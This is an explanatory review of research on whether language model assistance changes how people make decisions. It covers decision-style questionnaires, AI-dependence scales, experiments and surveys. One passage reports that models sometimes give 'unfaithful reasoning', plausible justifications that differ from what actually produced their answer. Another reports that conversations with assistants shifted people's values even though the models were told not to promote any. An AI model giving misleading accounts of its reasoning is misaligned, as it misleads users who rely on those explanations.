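# How large language model assistance changes the way people make decisions

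## What decision styles are and how they are measured

People now consult language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about decisions they used to make alone or with help from friends, colleagues and professionals. Without some description of how people make decisions, it is hard to tell whether this help changes the way they make them. Psychologists describe people by their decision style, which is their habitual way of approaching decisions. They usually measure it with questionnaires that are several decades older than language models.

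A woman who must answer a job offer by Friday could decide in a rational, intuitive or dependent style. In a rational style, she lists pay, commute and prospects, finds out what she does not yet know, and compares the new job with her present one. In an intuitive style, she notices that she felt at ease in the interview and dreaded going back to her desk afterwards, and she decides based on those feelings. In a dependent style, she asks her sister and a former manager what they would do before she decides. Any of these styles could lead her to accept the offer, and the job could still turn out to be a bad one. "Rational" here describes the procedure of gathering information and comparing options systematically, whether or not the resulting decision is correct.

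### The five styles and their scores

Vincent Harren proposed these three styles in 1979 in a model of how college students choose careers. In *Decision-making style* (1995), Scott and Bruce wrote questionnaire items for Harren's styles and for a fourth, avoidant style, and tested them on four groups of people. They then used factor analysis, a statistical procedure that identifies which items people tend to answer alike. They found a fifth cluster of items they had not planned for, which they named the spontaneous style.

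The result was the General Decision-Making Style questionnaire (GDMS), which has 25 items, five for each style. The 1995 article printed only 24 of them. The missing item, about exploring all of one's options, belongs to the rational scale, according to *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)*, a reference page from the University of British Columbia's Sauder business school. A typical rational item is "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way". An intuitive one is "When I make decisions, I tend to rely on my intuition", and a dependent one is "I rarely make important decisions without consulting other people".

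Respondents rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researcher adds up the five ratings for each style. Someone who answers the rational items with 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 gets a rational score of 20. Scores range from 5 to 25, and a person who gives the middle rating throughout gets 15 for each style. Each person gets five separate scores, with no overall total. There is no official cut-off above which someone counts as "a rational decider".

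Two large surveys give an idea of typical scores. *Decision-making styles in the context of colorectal cancer screening* (Douma, Uiters and Timmermans, 2020) gave the questionnaire to 1,282 Dutch adults, aged roughly 60 to 75, who had recently received their first invitation to a bowel cancer test. They described how they had decided whether to take it. For *A cross-sectional survey assessing factors associated with reading cancer screening information* (Ghanouni, Renzi and Waller, 2017), interviewers read the items aloud to people across England, who answered about important decisions in general. The English column below covers the 556 women in that paper's analysis of cervical screening. The figure in brackets is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean.

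| Style | Habit it describes | Dutch adults, one screening decision | English women, important decisions in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | searching thoroughly and weighing alternatives | 18.3 (2.7) | 19.6 (2.6) |
| Intuitive | relying on hunches and feelings | 17.7 (3.5) | 18.7 (2.7) |
| Dependent | seeking advice and direction from others | 13.1 (3.7) | 17.1 (3.5) |
| Avoidant | postponing or dodging the decision | 9.9 (3.4) | 13.6 (3.8) |
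| Spontaneous | deciding on the spot, to get it over with | 13.8 (3.0) | 14.5 (3.6) |

In both groups, the rational and intuitive styles had the highest scores, and many people scored high on both. Among the Dutch respondents, 86 percent scored 15 or more on the rational style and 75 percent did so on the intuitive style, so at least 61 percent did so on both. The correlation between the two scores was −.06, on a scale from −1 (one score always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (both always rise together). A person who says she reasons carefully is therefore about as likely as anyone else to say she trusts her intuition. If a study finds that people became "more intuitive" after using a language model, that doesn't show they became less rational.

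Some of the other styles overlap. In the Dutch data, intuitive scores correlated with spontaneous ones (.47). Dependent scores correlated with avoidant ones (.50), which fits someone who puts off a choice and hopes that somebody else will make it. Dependent scores also correlated weakly with rational ones (.25), perhaps because asking around can be a way of gathering information, as Douma and colleagues suggest. In *Variations in decision-making profiles by age and gender*, Delaney, Strough and Parker (2015) found three common combinations of scores among 1,075 American adults: one based on feeling and experience, one independent and self-controlled, and one that relies on other people.

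Scores from different studies may not be comparable. In the table, the English women's mean dependent score is four points above the Dutch one, more than a full standard deviation. The Dutch respondents were older and mostly men, and they were describing a choice that the screening programme expects people to make by themselves, while the English women were thinking of important decisions of any kind. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and the surveys can't separate them. It is therefore risky to compare style scores before and after people start using a language model unless the wording and the kind of decision stay the same.

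Individual scores are noisy as well. Researchers use Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1, to measure how closely people's answers to the five items of a scale correlate. The Dutch rational scale had a modest alpha of .68. The usual formula for the error in one person's score is the standard deviation times the square root of (1 − alpha), here 2.71 × √0.32, or about 1.5 points. The error in the difference between two such scores is larger by a factor of √2, or about 2.2 points. So if one person's rational score drops from 19 to 16 over a few months, the drop could easily be noise. The average of several hundred people is far more stable, so research on changes in style has to rely on such averages.

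Psychologists also disagree about whether there are five styles. Leykin (2010), in *Decision-making styles and depressive symptomatology*, pooled items from several questionnaires, added new ones and identified seven styles, including "anxious" and "brooding". In the same study, people with more depressive symptoms described themselves as more avoidant and less intuitive. It is unclear which causes which, but style scores are evidently related to a person's state of mind as well as to settled habit.

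### Style, ability, behaviour and decision quality

A style score summarizes how people describe their own decision-making, and there is little evidence that it measures how well they decide. In the best-known comparison, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) compared GDMS scores with performance on a battery of tasks that measure decision-making competence. UBC Sauder lists correlations with competence of .22 for the rational style, −.21 for the avoidant and −.29 for the spontaneous, and no reliable correlation for the intuitive or dependent styles. A correlation of .22 means that rational-style scores account for about 5 percent of the variance in competence.

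The same researchers also looked at how people's past decisions had turned out. Better outcomes were associated with higher rational scores (.21) and, slightly, with higher intuitive scores (.16). Dependent scores, which reflect a habit of relying on advice, again showed no reliable relation. That advice came from other people, and it is unclear how far the result applies to advice from machines.

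What people actually do when they face a decision is a separate question. Galotti, Ciner and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-making Styles in a Real-Life Decision*, studied 133 first-year students at an American college who were about 15 months away from declaring their major. The students filled in an expanded GDMS and questionnaires on planning and on attitudes to learning. They also listed the majors they were considering, the criteria they were using and the sources they had consulted. On average, they listed about five majors, six criteria and between two and three sources.

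The researchers expected students who described themselves as rational to consider more options and consult more information. They combined the questionnaires into four broad scores and correlated these with four measures of how much information each student was handling. Only one of the 16 correlations reached statistical significance, about what chance alone would produce. In that one, students who scored as more rational and planful were considering slightly fewer majors, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The scores did correlate with how students described their process, such as how much they thought they used specific criteria. Galotti and colleagues concluded that style may affect how people frame a decision more than how they gather information for it.

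That is one small group at one selective college, and in a sample of that size a correlation weaker than about .17 would not have been significant. Ghanouni and colleagues did find a link to behaviour in their much larger survey. Each extra point on the rational scale multiplied the odds of having read more of the cervical screening leaflet by 1.13, so a woman one standard deviation above another had odds about 37 percent higher. There was no reliable link for the breast screening leaflet. The reading was also self-reported, and people who see themselves as careful may overstate how much they read. In a 2004 study of military officers by Thunholm, which UBC Sauder also summarises, people who scored higher on a test of wanting to make a good impression tended to have higher rational scores (a correlation of .20) and lower intuitive, avoidant and spontaneous scores.

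Decision styles are best understood as tendencies. Leykin compares them to personality traits, which make some behaviour more likely across many situations but don't determine what a person does in any one of them. People also change their approach to suit the decision, and someone who spends an hour comparing laptops may choose lunch in ten seconds.

Research on language models has to keep three measurements separate: the style a person reports, her behaviour on a task while the model is available, and her unaided performance. These can easily differ. The woman with the job offer might keep rating herself as a rational decider, accept the model's choice without reading its reasons, and still be able to compare two jobs on paper when her internet connection is down.

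### Intuition, deliberation and the Cognitive Reflection Test

Many researchers use a simpler division than the GDMS's and classify people as intuitive or deliberative deciders. Douma and colleagues trace this division to dual-process theories, which divide thinking into two kinds. The first, intuition, is fast, automatic and nearly effortless, as when someone senses another person's mood from their face. The second, which this literature calls analytical reasoning, is slow and effortful and proceeds step by step, as in long division. In the usual account, people reach a first answer by intuition and sometimes check it with analytical reasoning.

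The main criticism is that the features in each list do not reliably occur together. If there were two kinds of thinking, fast thinking should also be unconscious, effortless and hard to control, and slow thinking should have the opposite features. The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that mental processes mix these features freely. For example, a practised accountant can spot an error in a column at a glance, using a rule she learned laboriously and can still state, and an anxious person can brood for hours without reasoning. Defenders of the two-kinds view, such as Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, had already conceded much of this. They hold that only its need for working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once) defines slow thinking, and that the other features are typical but not required.

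The dispute matters for measurement because experimenters often take a quick answer as a sign that someone did not think, and speed may not always occur together with the other features. The near-zero correlation between rational and intuitive scores is another reason not to treat intuition and deliberation as two ends of one scale, at least in self-reports.

The standard way to measure the difference in performance is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick, a researcher on decision-making, introduced in 2005. It consists of short problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Ten cents comes to mind almost at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair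 $1.20.

The arithmetic is easy, and nearly everyone who checks their first answer can see that it is wrong, so the test is meant to measure whether people stop to check. It is an imperfect measure because people who are good with numbers have an advantage, some people see the right answer immediately, and the original problems are so well known that many respondents remember them. Its great strength compared with the GDMS is that people cannot score well just by describing themselves as thoughtful. This makes it attractive to experimenters who study AI advice. They can put a model's answer next to the tempting wrong one, though a correct answer may then come from the model rather than the person.

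Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking, which is different from being able to do it. Someone who enjoys puzzles can still get the bat-and-ball problem wrong, and a person who dislikes comparing pension plans may do it properly because the money matters. A short version of the questionnaire that measures it has six items, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Respondents rate how well each item describes them from 1 to 5, giving a total between 6 and 30.

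### Dependence on people and dependence on models

The GDMS can miss reliance on language models because its dependent items are about other people. Besides the item on consulting others, the version that Galotti and colleagues used includes "I often need the assistance of other people when making decisions". Someone who now asks ChatGPT instead of her friends about every purchase and awkward email can truthfully disagree with both items. Her dependent score could fall while her reliance on advice increases.

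Newer scales measure dependence on AI directly. The one closest to decision-making is the LLM-D12, a twelve-item questionnaire first validated in English and since translated. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026), respondents think of the model they use most and rate each item from 1 to 6, with no neutral option. Six items measure instrumental dependency, which is reliance on the model for tasks and decisions. The other six measure relationship dependency, which is treating the model as company, with items such as "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". Scores on each subscale range from 6 to 36.

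Four of the six instrumental items concern decisions, and *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) lists what each is meant to capture. "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" covers reliance on the model as the main source of help. Two others cover lower confidence and unease when deciding without it. The fourth is about turning to the model for decisions that one could make alone "with some effort". It covers cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid while still directing the reasoning. This item is perhaps the most useful for studying decision style, since it separates people who need the help from people who find it convenient.

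Tran and colleagues gave the Spanish version to 386 adults in Spain, whose average age was 28. Four fifths of them mainly used ChatGPT. The study included only people who used a model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one, but the average answer to every item was still on the disagreeing side of the scale. The convenience item averaged 3.0 out of 6, and the item about feeling uneasy when deciding without the model averaged 2.1. These users turned to the model fairly readily but reported that they didn't feel lost without it.

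The scale has weaknesses. Items within each half are consistent with one another (alphas of .86 and .85), and a two-part model fits the answers much better than a one-part model, but the fit is middling. A standard index of misfit was .10, and researchers usually want .08 or less. Scores showed no relation to need for cognition, which Tran and colleagues take as a sign that the scale measures something more specific than a dislike of thinking. That may be right, but the sample left out light users, and a link that exists across the whole population can disappear in a sample of only heavy users.

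At least five other questionnaires cover similar ground, most of them modelled on tests for addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, has eleven items covering preoccupation, withdrawal, loss of control and the like. Such scales can identify people whose use has become compulsive. They are less helpful for studying decisions because, as Tran and colleagues point out, someone who uses a model heavily to work faster and someone who uses it to feel less lonely may get similar scores. All these questionnaires, including the LLM-D12, rely on self-reports. They can show that people feel less confident without the model, but not whether they decide worse without it or whether the advice they rely on is good.

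### What a model can do in a decision

Language models can help people make decisions in different ways, so how much a person relies on a model is only part of what matters. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) sorts these kinds of help by the economist Herbert Simon's three phases of a decision: recognising the problem and gathering information, working out criteria and alternatives, and choosing. Sorting them by how much of the thinking the person still does is more useful for studying decision styles.

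The model can recommend an option, as when the woman with the job offer describes both jobs and it tells her to take the new one. It can also explain, either by giving reasons for that recommendation or by setting out what a clause in the contract would mean for her. She can check the reasons, but they are sometimes plausible justifications that differ from what actually produced the answer. Eigner and Händler list this "unfaithful reasoning" among the known faults of language models.

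The assistant can instead structure the problem by proposing criteria, laying out the two jobs side by side, or suggesting an option she had overlooked, such as asking her present employer for a raise, while leaving the weighing to her. Or it can respond with questions, such as what would have to change for her to stay, or whether she has spoken to anyone who left the new company. She then has to supply the answers, and may find that she doesn't have them. A single conversation often includes all these kinds of help, and someone who began by asking for help with a list of pros and cons can end by asking which job to take.

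## Do decision styles change after people use a language model?

No published study appears to have given people the GDMS, or any similar questionnaire, before and after a period of making decisions with a language model. Doing so, with a comparison group that made the same decisions without the model, would be the most direct way to find out whether a model's help changes how people decide. Nobody knows whether rational, intuitive or dependent scores change after people use a language model, or by how much, and this is the central gap in the evidence on decision style.

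Researchers who study language models mostly use these questionnaires to describe people beforehand. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, tested an assistant that structures people's thinking and leaves the choice to them. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time and noted what seemed important. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, summarised their notes on request and then asked about their priorities or what they still needed to know. People chose more accurately and felt more confident with this help. If any kind of assistance raises rational scores, it is probably this kind, but participants filled in the GDMS only before the task. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), which also treats style as a starting point, found that people who habitually leave decisions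 to others relied more on ChatGPT.

### The two nearest measurements

The closest thing to a controlled test used a music program rather than a language model. Zhu and Xia (2026), in *The effects of AI second opinions on collaborative confidence and decision-making*, studied 150 master's students at three Chinese universities who were training to accompany singers on the piano. The students completed a 38-item questionnaire on intuitive and analytical decision-making. A week later, each drafted an accompaniment for a song. A randomly chosen half then ran the melody through NetEase Tianyin, an AI tool that generates arrangements, and revised their drafts using its suggestions. The others revised alone. Everyone answered the questionnaire again at the end of the session, which lasted about 90 minutes.

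Average decision-style scores hardly changed, going from 2.99 to 2.94 on a five-point scale in the AI group and staying at 2.98 in the control group. The difference between those changes was about a quarter of a standard deviation and was not statistically significant (p = .538). But in the same session, students who had used the AI tool reported becoming more confident and less anxious about performing.

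Zhu and Xia suggest that style is a stable trait that a single session is unlikely to alter. A stable trait, measured well, would give a high correlation between students' scores before and after the session, but the averages, standard deviations and test statistics they published imply practically no correlation in the AI group. The questionnaire has separate intuitive and analytical scales, but Zhu and Xia report one overall style score, so opposite movements on the two scales may have cancelled out. They estimate that they had about a one in two chance of detecting a moderate change, and they warn readers not to take the result as strong evidence that AI leaves style unaffected.

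The other measurement did use the GDMS, but the participants had no contact with a language model. Li, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TUX*, had 241 American adults fill in the questionnaire and then play a guessing game. For example, players had to place bungee jumping on a line from "stressful" to "thrilling" where they thought a like-minded person would put it. Afterwards they answered items modelled on the GDMS about how they had made their decisions. The session typically took 12 minutes.

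Intuitive scores rose by 0.58 and spontaneous scores by 0.25, while avoidant scores fell by 0.53. Rational scores stayed the same, and a stand-in for the dependent score fell by 0.22. The intuitive change was large, at more than half the standard deviation of the individual changes. But the party game calls for hunches, and the players reported, probably correctly, that they had used them, so it would be odd to conclude that the game had given them a more intuitive style. The later items also differed from the earlier ones. The dependent items, for instance, were now about relying on cues in the task rather than on other people. Li and colleagues therefore treat the changes as descriptions of how people thought they had played. If the same people had spent those 12 minutes with ChatGPT, readers could easily have mistaken the same figures for evidence that language models make people more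 intuitive.

### What a drop in rational scores could mean

Suppose that 100 people have an average rational score of 18.3, the mean in Douma and colleagues' Dutch survey, and that their average falls to 17.0 after three months of regular language model use. The drop of 1.3 points is 0.48, or about half, of the survey's standard deviation of 2.7.

A drop of that size is equivalent to everyone lowering one of their five answers by one step and about a third of them lowering a second answer by one step too. The average person would now score below roughly two thirds of the original group. If people's first and second scores correlate at .6, which is plausible for a short questionnaire, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from about 0.8 to 1.8 points. Chance would therefore be a poor explanation for the drop, but that does not show that the model caused it.

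One alternative explanation is regression to the mean. A very high score usually reflects some luck as well as a real tendency, and the luck tends not to repeat. If a researcher selects the most rational users, whose first scores average 22, and first and second scores correlate at .68, their expected second average is 18.3 + 0.68 × (22 − 18.3), or 20.8. Their average falls by 1.2 points although nobody has changed. Similarly, a group that starts at 14.6 gains 1.2 points. A researcher who compared the two groups might wrongly conclude that using the model lowers high scores and raises low ones. Regression can't explain much of the drop in the main example if the 100 people are typical of a population that averages 18.3. It becomes a serious problem when a study recruits high scorers or reports their results separately.

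The people who answer the second time may also differ from those who answered the first time. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) surveyed physics students about language models before and after a lesson. The share who agreed with a statement giving deadlines as a reason for using the models rose from 65 to 88 percent. But the two surveys did not reach the same set of students, so the lesson may not have caused the rise. In the GDMS example, the average would fall if the most deliberate people dropped out.

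People also adjust their answers to whoever they think will read them. Participants who guess that the researcher expects AI to make them lazy may go along with the idea or defend themselves against it. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, measured a related effect in 12 studies with 13,342 people. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and read that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, those who expected the AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than those who expected a person. Changing the assessor named in the instructions shifted each rating by a little over 0.4 standard deviations, close to the size of the drop in the worked example. This seems to happen mainly because people believe AI values analytical qualities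 more than human assessors do.

A further study by Goergen and colleagues had 1,138 people describe themselves twice, at least four days apart. People who switched from a human assessor to an AI described themselves as more analytical the second time, and people who switched the other way described themselves as less analytical. Because the descriptions changed with the assessor in both directions, people had probably changed how they presented themselves rather than their habits. De Bellis puts the conclusion more strongly in a University of St.Gallen summary: "We become what we believe AI wants to see". The study also looked at people being assessed by an AI rather than getting help from one.

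The finding still matters for measuring changes in decision style. If the questionnaire appears in the same window as the chat, participants may describe themselves as more rational than they otherwise would because they assume an AI will read their answers. This could hide a real drop in rational decision style.

Using a model may also change how people interpret the questions. One GDMS item reads "My decision-making requires careful thought". Someone who has watched a model list twelve considerations for renting a flat may feel that her usual three no longer count as careful thought, and rate herself lower although she decides as she did before. Or she may count reading the model's comparison as careful thought, and keep her old rating while comparing less herself. Researchers can check for this by asking people at the end of the study to rate how they made decisions at the start. If these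 ratings are lower than the original ones, people's standards may have risen. Memory is unreliable, though, so it is safer to observe what people do as well.

### A shift that faded by the next task

Bedwell (2025) points out in *Decision-Making Styles and Models of Decision-Making* that a person can move between styles, so a questionnaire can also pick up a temporary state of mind. An experiment on values shows that self-reports can shift and then shift back quickly.

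Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas. In one, someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. They had no AI help with the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people reason without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

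The main outcome was how much importance people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Compared with the group that read the fixed text, people who had talked to a model moved towards personal values by 0.43 points on a six-point scale with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations). The shifts came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, the group of values concerned with success and status.

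After the third dilemma, which took people about six minutes, the differences from the comparison group were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a smaller lasting shift. At this stage, though not earlier, people who had talked to a model varied less than those who had read the fixed text in how strongly they favoured some values over others, but they did not appear to have converged on the same values.

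The conversations also influenced what people wrote. Their advice on the second dilemma was more similar to the messages the model had sent them than to messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people who thought more highly of the model had shifted further.

Decision style is how people go about making a decision, and these findings concern only what they weigh in it. Someone can give more weight to salary after a systematic comparison or because of a hunch, so the experiment doesn't show that anybody became more or less rational. It does show that the timing of a questionnaire matters a lot, because one that people answer straight after a conversation could record a change of half a standard deviation that is gone a few minutes later.

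It is also unclear what caused the shift. People who talked to a model spent nearly four minutes longer on that part of the study than people who read the text, and the model's replies could include points that the text did not. The shift could have come from the conversation itself, the extra time or the extra content.

### Managers and heavy users

Language models may also influence which solutions people propose. In *GenAI tools and decision-making*, Geleilate and Humberd (2024) gave managers a problem about employee behaviour and working conditions. Those who worked on it with ChatGPT were more likely to propose solutions based on control than solutions centred on people. Geleilate and Humberd warn that such tools may push leaders towards a rigid, control-based style.

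Favouring control is a style of management, and it can go with any decision style. A manager who decides to supervise her staff more closely may have compared five alternatives or taken the first idea that came up. The managers' answers may also have become more controlling simply because ChatGPT suggested stricter rules and they included them, without any change in how they think. Researchers could test this by giving the same managers a new problem without ChatGPT and seeing whether they still favour control.

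Interviews better show how people make everyday decisions with a model. In *Beyond Tools*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 78 people and interviewed the seven heaviest all-round users, most of them students in their twenties. Each had used a language model for at least 13 of 22 everyday tasks, such as choosing a recipe or dealing with a conflict.

These users often consulted the model about choices they were already leaning towards. One student asked it about impulse purchases because she wanted to be told not to make them, and another because he knew it would probably help him justify his. They also chose carefully which tasks to delegate. The second student left his travel plans to the model but enjoyed picking a laptop himself, and a doctoral student delegated coursework and administration to save his energy for research. Users accepted the model's suggestions on delegated tasks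 without looking further. The same person could be analytical about one purchase and almost entirely passive about another, and a single decision-style score would average out this difference.

Several of them also preferred the model to human advisers on personal matters because they felt less judged. The dependent-style items of the General Decision-Making Style (GDMS) scale can miss this kind of reliance.

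Two of the seven worried that their creative or problem-solving abilities were declining, but the group planned to keep using language models as much as before or more. One of the two reasoned that the models' problem-solving would improve much faster than his own, so he would do better to learn to use them well. These accounts can help researchers decide what to ask in a questionnaire. They can't establish that the models changed anyone, because Kim and colleagues had no measurements from before these people used them and no comparison group. People who already wanted reassurance may have been more likely to become heavy users.

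One study hints that using a model can leave people with a more reflective habit. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes an AI tool that asked actors questions while they wrote journal entries about their characters. After the researchers removed the tool, the actors reported that they still remembered its style of questioning or came up with similar questions themselves, with an average rating of 4.87 out of 7. The paper presents this as a lasting cognitive habit, but a self-reported average less than one point above the middle of the scale is weak evidence for that. The questions were also about interpreting a character, and it is unclear whether the actors would ask themselves anything similar before a practical decision such as signing a lease.

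### A study that could measure the change

Rahman and colleagues' experiment has many of the features that a good study of decision style would need. They assigned people at random and measured them again once they no longer had the model. They told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing language models, without mentioning changes in values. They also split a long values questionnaire into three equivalent forms, so that nobody answered the same item twice, and tested those forms on 100 other people beforehand. The GDMS has only five items per style, which is too few to split this way. Researchers would have to write and test more items, or reuse the same ones and leave enough time for people to forget their earlier answers.

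A study of whether language models change decision styles would need at least four randomly assigned groups: one that decides unaided, one that uses a paper worksheet to list options and criteria, one that uses a model that recommends an option, and one that uses a model that only asks questions. Participants would bring their own decisions over several weeks, since a single session can hardly change a habit. Comparing the model groups with the worksheet group would show whether a language model has effects that other structured help does not. Zhu and Xia acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of any outside input, because their control group received none.

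Everyone would complete the GDMS a week or more before the study begins, in a survey that also covers unrelated topics, and again right after the last assisted decision, a week later and three months later. The researchers would tell all the groups that the same human team reads the answers. At the last two surveys, participants would also make a new decision without help while the researchers record how many options they consider and how much information they look up. If rational scores fell while this behaviour stayed the same, a change in what participants count as "careful thought" would become a more likely explanation. If scores fell immediately but had recovered after a week, the drop would reflect a temporary state.

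The effect of using a model is the difference between the groups' changes in score. If rational scores fall by 1.3 points among people who use a model and by 0.9 among people who decide unaided, the model accounts for only 0.4 points of the drop, or about 0.15 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a study needs only about 40 people per group, again assuming that first and second scores correlate at .6. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly half a point on the rational scale, it needs about 250 per group, or 1,000 people across four groups. Goergen and colleagues lost almost a quarter of their participants between two surveys only days apart. At that rate the study would have to start with about 1,300 people, and over three months it would probably lose a larger share.

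## Surveys linking AI use with less analytical thinking

Researchers lack before-and-after measurements of decision style, so they have relied mostly on surveys that compare people at a single point in time. In several of these surveys, people who use AI more, or depend on it more, describe themselves as less reflective and less critical. Using AI may make people less analytical, but the same pattern would appear if less analytical people were quicker to turn to AI.

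Most of the surveys measure critical thinking, which means questioning claims, weighing evidence and considering alternatives. This overlaps with analytical reasoning, but the usual questionnaires ask people how inclined they are to think this way, not how well they do it.

### Associations among students and workers

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities in spring 2025. All the measures were self-reported, with students rating statements about their coursework habits and how much they used and trusted generative AI. Students who used AI more reported less reflection, meaning they monitored their own understanding less (standardised coefficient −0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand why something works (−0.21). The first coefficient means that a student one standard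 deviation above average in AI use would be expected to score 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection.

Choudhuri and colleagues also looked at which students were most prone to this. AI use was heavier among students who enjoyed technology for its own sake, tolerated risk or felt confident with computers, all traits that STEM courses tend to prize. The researchers estimated how a trait relates to a thinking habit by multiplying the trait's link with AI use by the link between use and that habit. For trust in AI, the link with use (0.64) times the link between use and critical thinking (−0.41) gives −0.26. The corresponding figures for reflection were −0.11 for enjoying technology, −0.15 for risk tolerance and −0.17 for confidence with computers.

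Confident students used AI more, and students who used AI more reported less reflection. Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that confident students are particularly susceptible to disengaging when they use AI routinely. This stronger claim implies that a confident student loses more than an unconfident one who uses AI just as much, which the researchers did not test in their model. The associations were much the same among junior and senior students, and among those with more and less experience of AI.

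The size of the reflection result also calls for some caution, because one underlying attitude may have shaped people's answers about both AI and reflection. Researchers often use an index to check whether two questionnaires measure separate things, and it should stay below .90. The index was .81 for AI use and reflection and .84 for trust in AI and reflection, which is surprisingly high for things as different as trusting software and noticing gaps in one's own understanding.

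Wei and Wang (2026), in *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning*, distinguished how often people use AI from how much they depend on it. They surveyed 648 medical students in Zhejiang Province, China, three times, about four weeks apart. The first survey covered dependence on AI, including whether students let it do analysis they could have done themselves. The second covered critical thinking, and the third covered diagnostic thinking, such as how flexibly students said they approach a case. More dependent students scored lower on critical thinking (−0.379) and diagnostic thinking (−0.320). After accounting for dependence, how often students used AI had almost no association with either score (0.017 and −0.001).

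A student who consults a model every day after working out her own diagnosis may therefore have little in common with one who consults it weekly and copies the answer. But some of the association may come from the wording of the questions, because a student who admits to leaving analysis to AI is also reporting how willing she is to analyse. Wei and Wang also stress that the diagnostic questionnaire records a style of thinking and doesn't show whether students diagnose patients correctly. All 648 students completed all three rounds, which is also unusual, since anonymous online surveys nearly always lose participants.

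In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week to describe three real tasks each, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated how much effort six mental activities, from recalling facts to judging the quality of ideas, had taken compared with working without AI. They reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples (59 percent), and less effort overall.

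Participants in Lee and colleagues' survey were less likely to report thinking critically on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely to report it where they had more confidence in their own ability. Those who generally reflected on their work also reported more critical thinking when they used AI. The survey did not test anyone's thinking or compare heavy users with light ones.

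Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) has the broadest sample of these surveys, drawing on questionnaires and interviews with 666 people of different ages and educational backgrounds. People who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking. Cognitive offloading statistically accounted for at least part of this link, because frequent users handed over more mental work and people who did so scored lower. The article refers to critical thinking "abilities" and lists a standardised test, the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, among its keywords. But Gerlich describes the method as surveys and interviews, so the result is best treated as survey evidence rather than as a measurement of how well people reason. "AI tools" here also includes virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, so someone who follows Netflix's suggestions but never uses ChatGPT counts as an AI user.

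### From a correlation to a cause

Concluding from these associations that AI use reduces analytical thinking requires three further assumptions. The first is that heavier users were about as analytical as lighter users before they started using AI. The second is that no other difference between the groups, such as age, education or workload, can explain the gap. The third is that lower scores mean people think less, rather than at a different stage of the task.

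None of these surveys compared people's scores before and after they started using AI. Wei and Wang surveyed students in three rounds, but they measured critical thinking only in the second and diagnostic thinking only in the third, so the study has no starting score for either. They acknowledge that students with weaker reasoning may have been more inclined to depend on AI in the first place.

The choice of which variable to treat as the cause can be somewhat arbitrary. In *From Critical Thinking to Passive Acceptance*, Zuin and Donadel (2026) measured critical thinking with the same scale that Choudhuri and colleagues had adapted, but treated it as a cause, rather than an effect, of how people use AI. They surveyed 383 Italian university students, 332 of whom had used generative AI for their studies in the previous three months. These students reported how often they used its output without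 substantial changes in six kinds of task. Again, all the answers were self-reported.

Students who scored higher on a critical thinking scale tended to use unmodified AI output less often, but the association was statistically significant only for information search. For that task, a student who scored ten points higher on the scale, which runs from 11 to 55, would be expected to score about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale of accepting output as it was, a modest difference. The full statistical models, which also included age, sex, field of study and fatigue, explained only 6 to 9 percent of the differences between students in the tasks where the models had any explanatory power.

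A one-off survey can't show whether using AI reduced students' critical thinking or less critical students relied on AI more to begin with. Zuin and Donadel would have found the same negative association if the first were true, and Choudhuri and colleagues would have found it if the second were.

### Do less analytical people turn to AI more?

Some evidence suggests that people's existing tendencies affect how they use AI. Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency*, surveyed 576 students and found that those who preferred quick, low-effort rewards were more dependent on AI. But the survey collected all its answers at one time, so regular AI use might also have led students to expect quick rewards. Experiments also link low need for cognition and high trust in AI to following a model's wrong answers.

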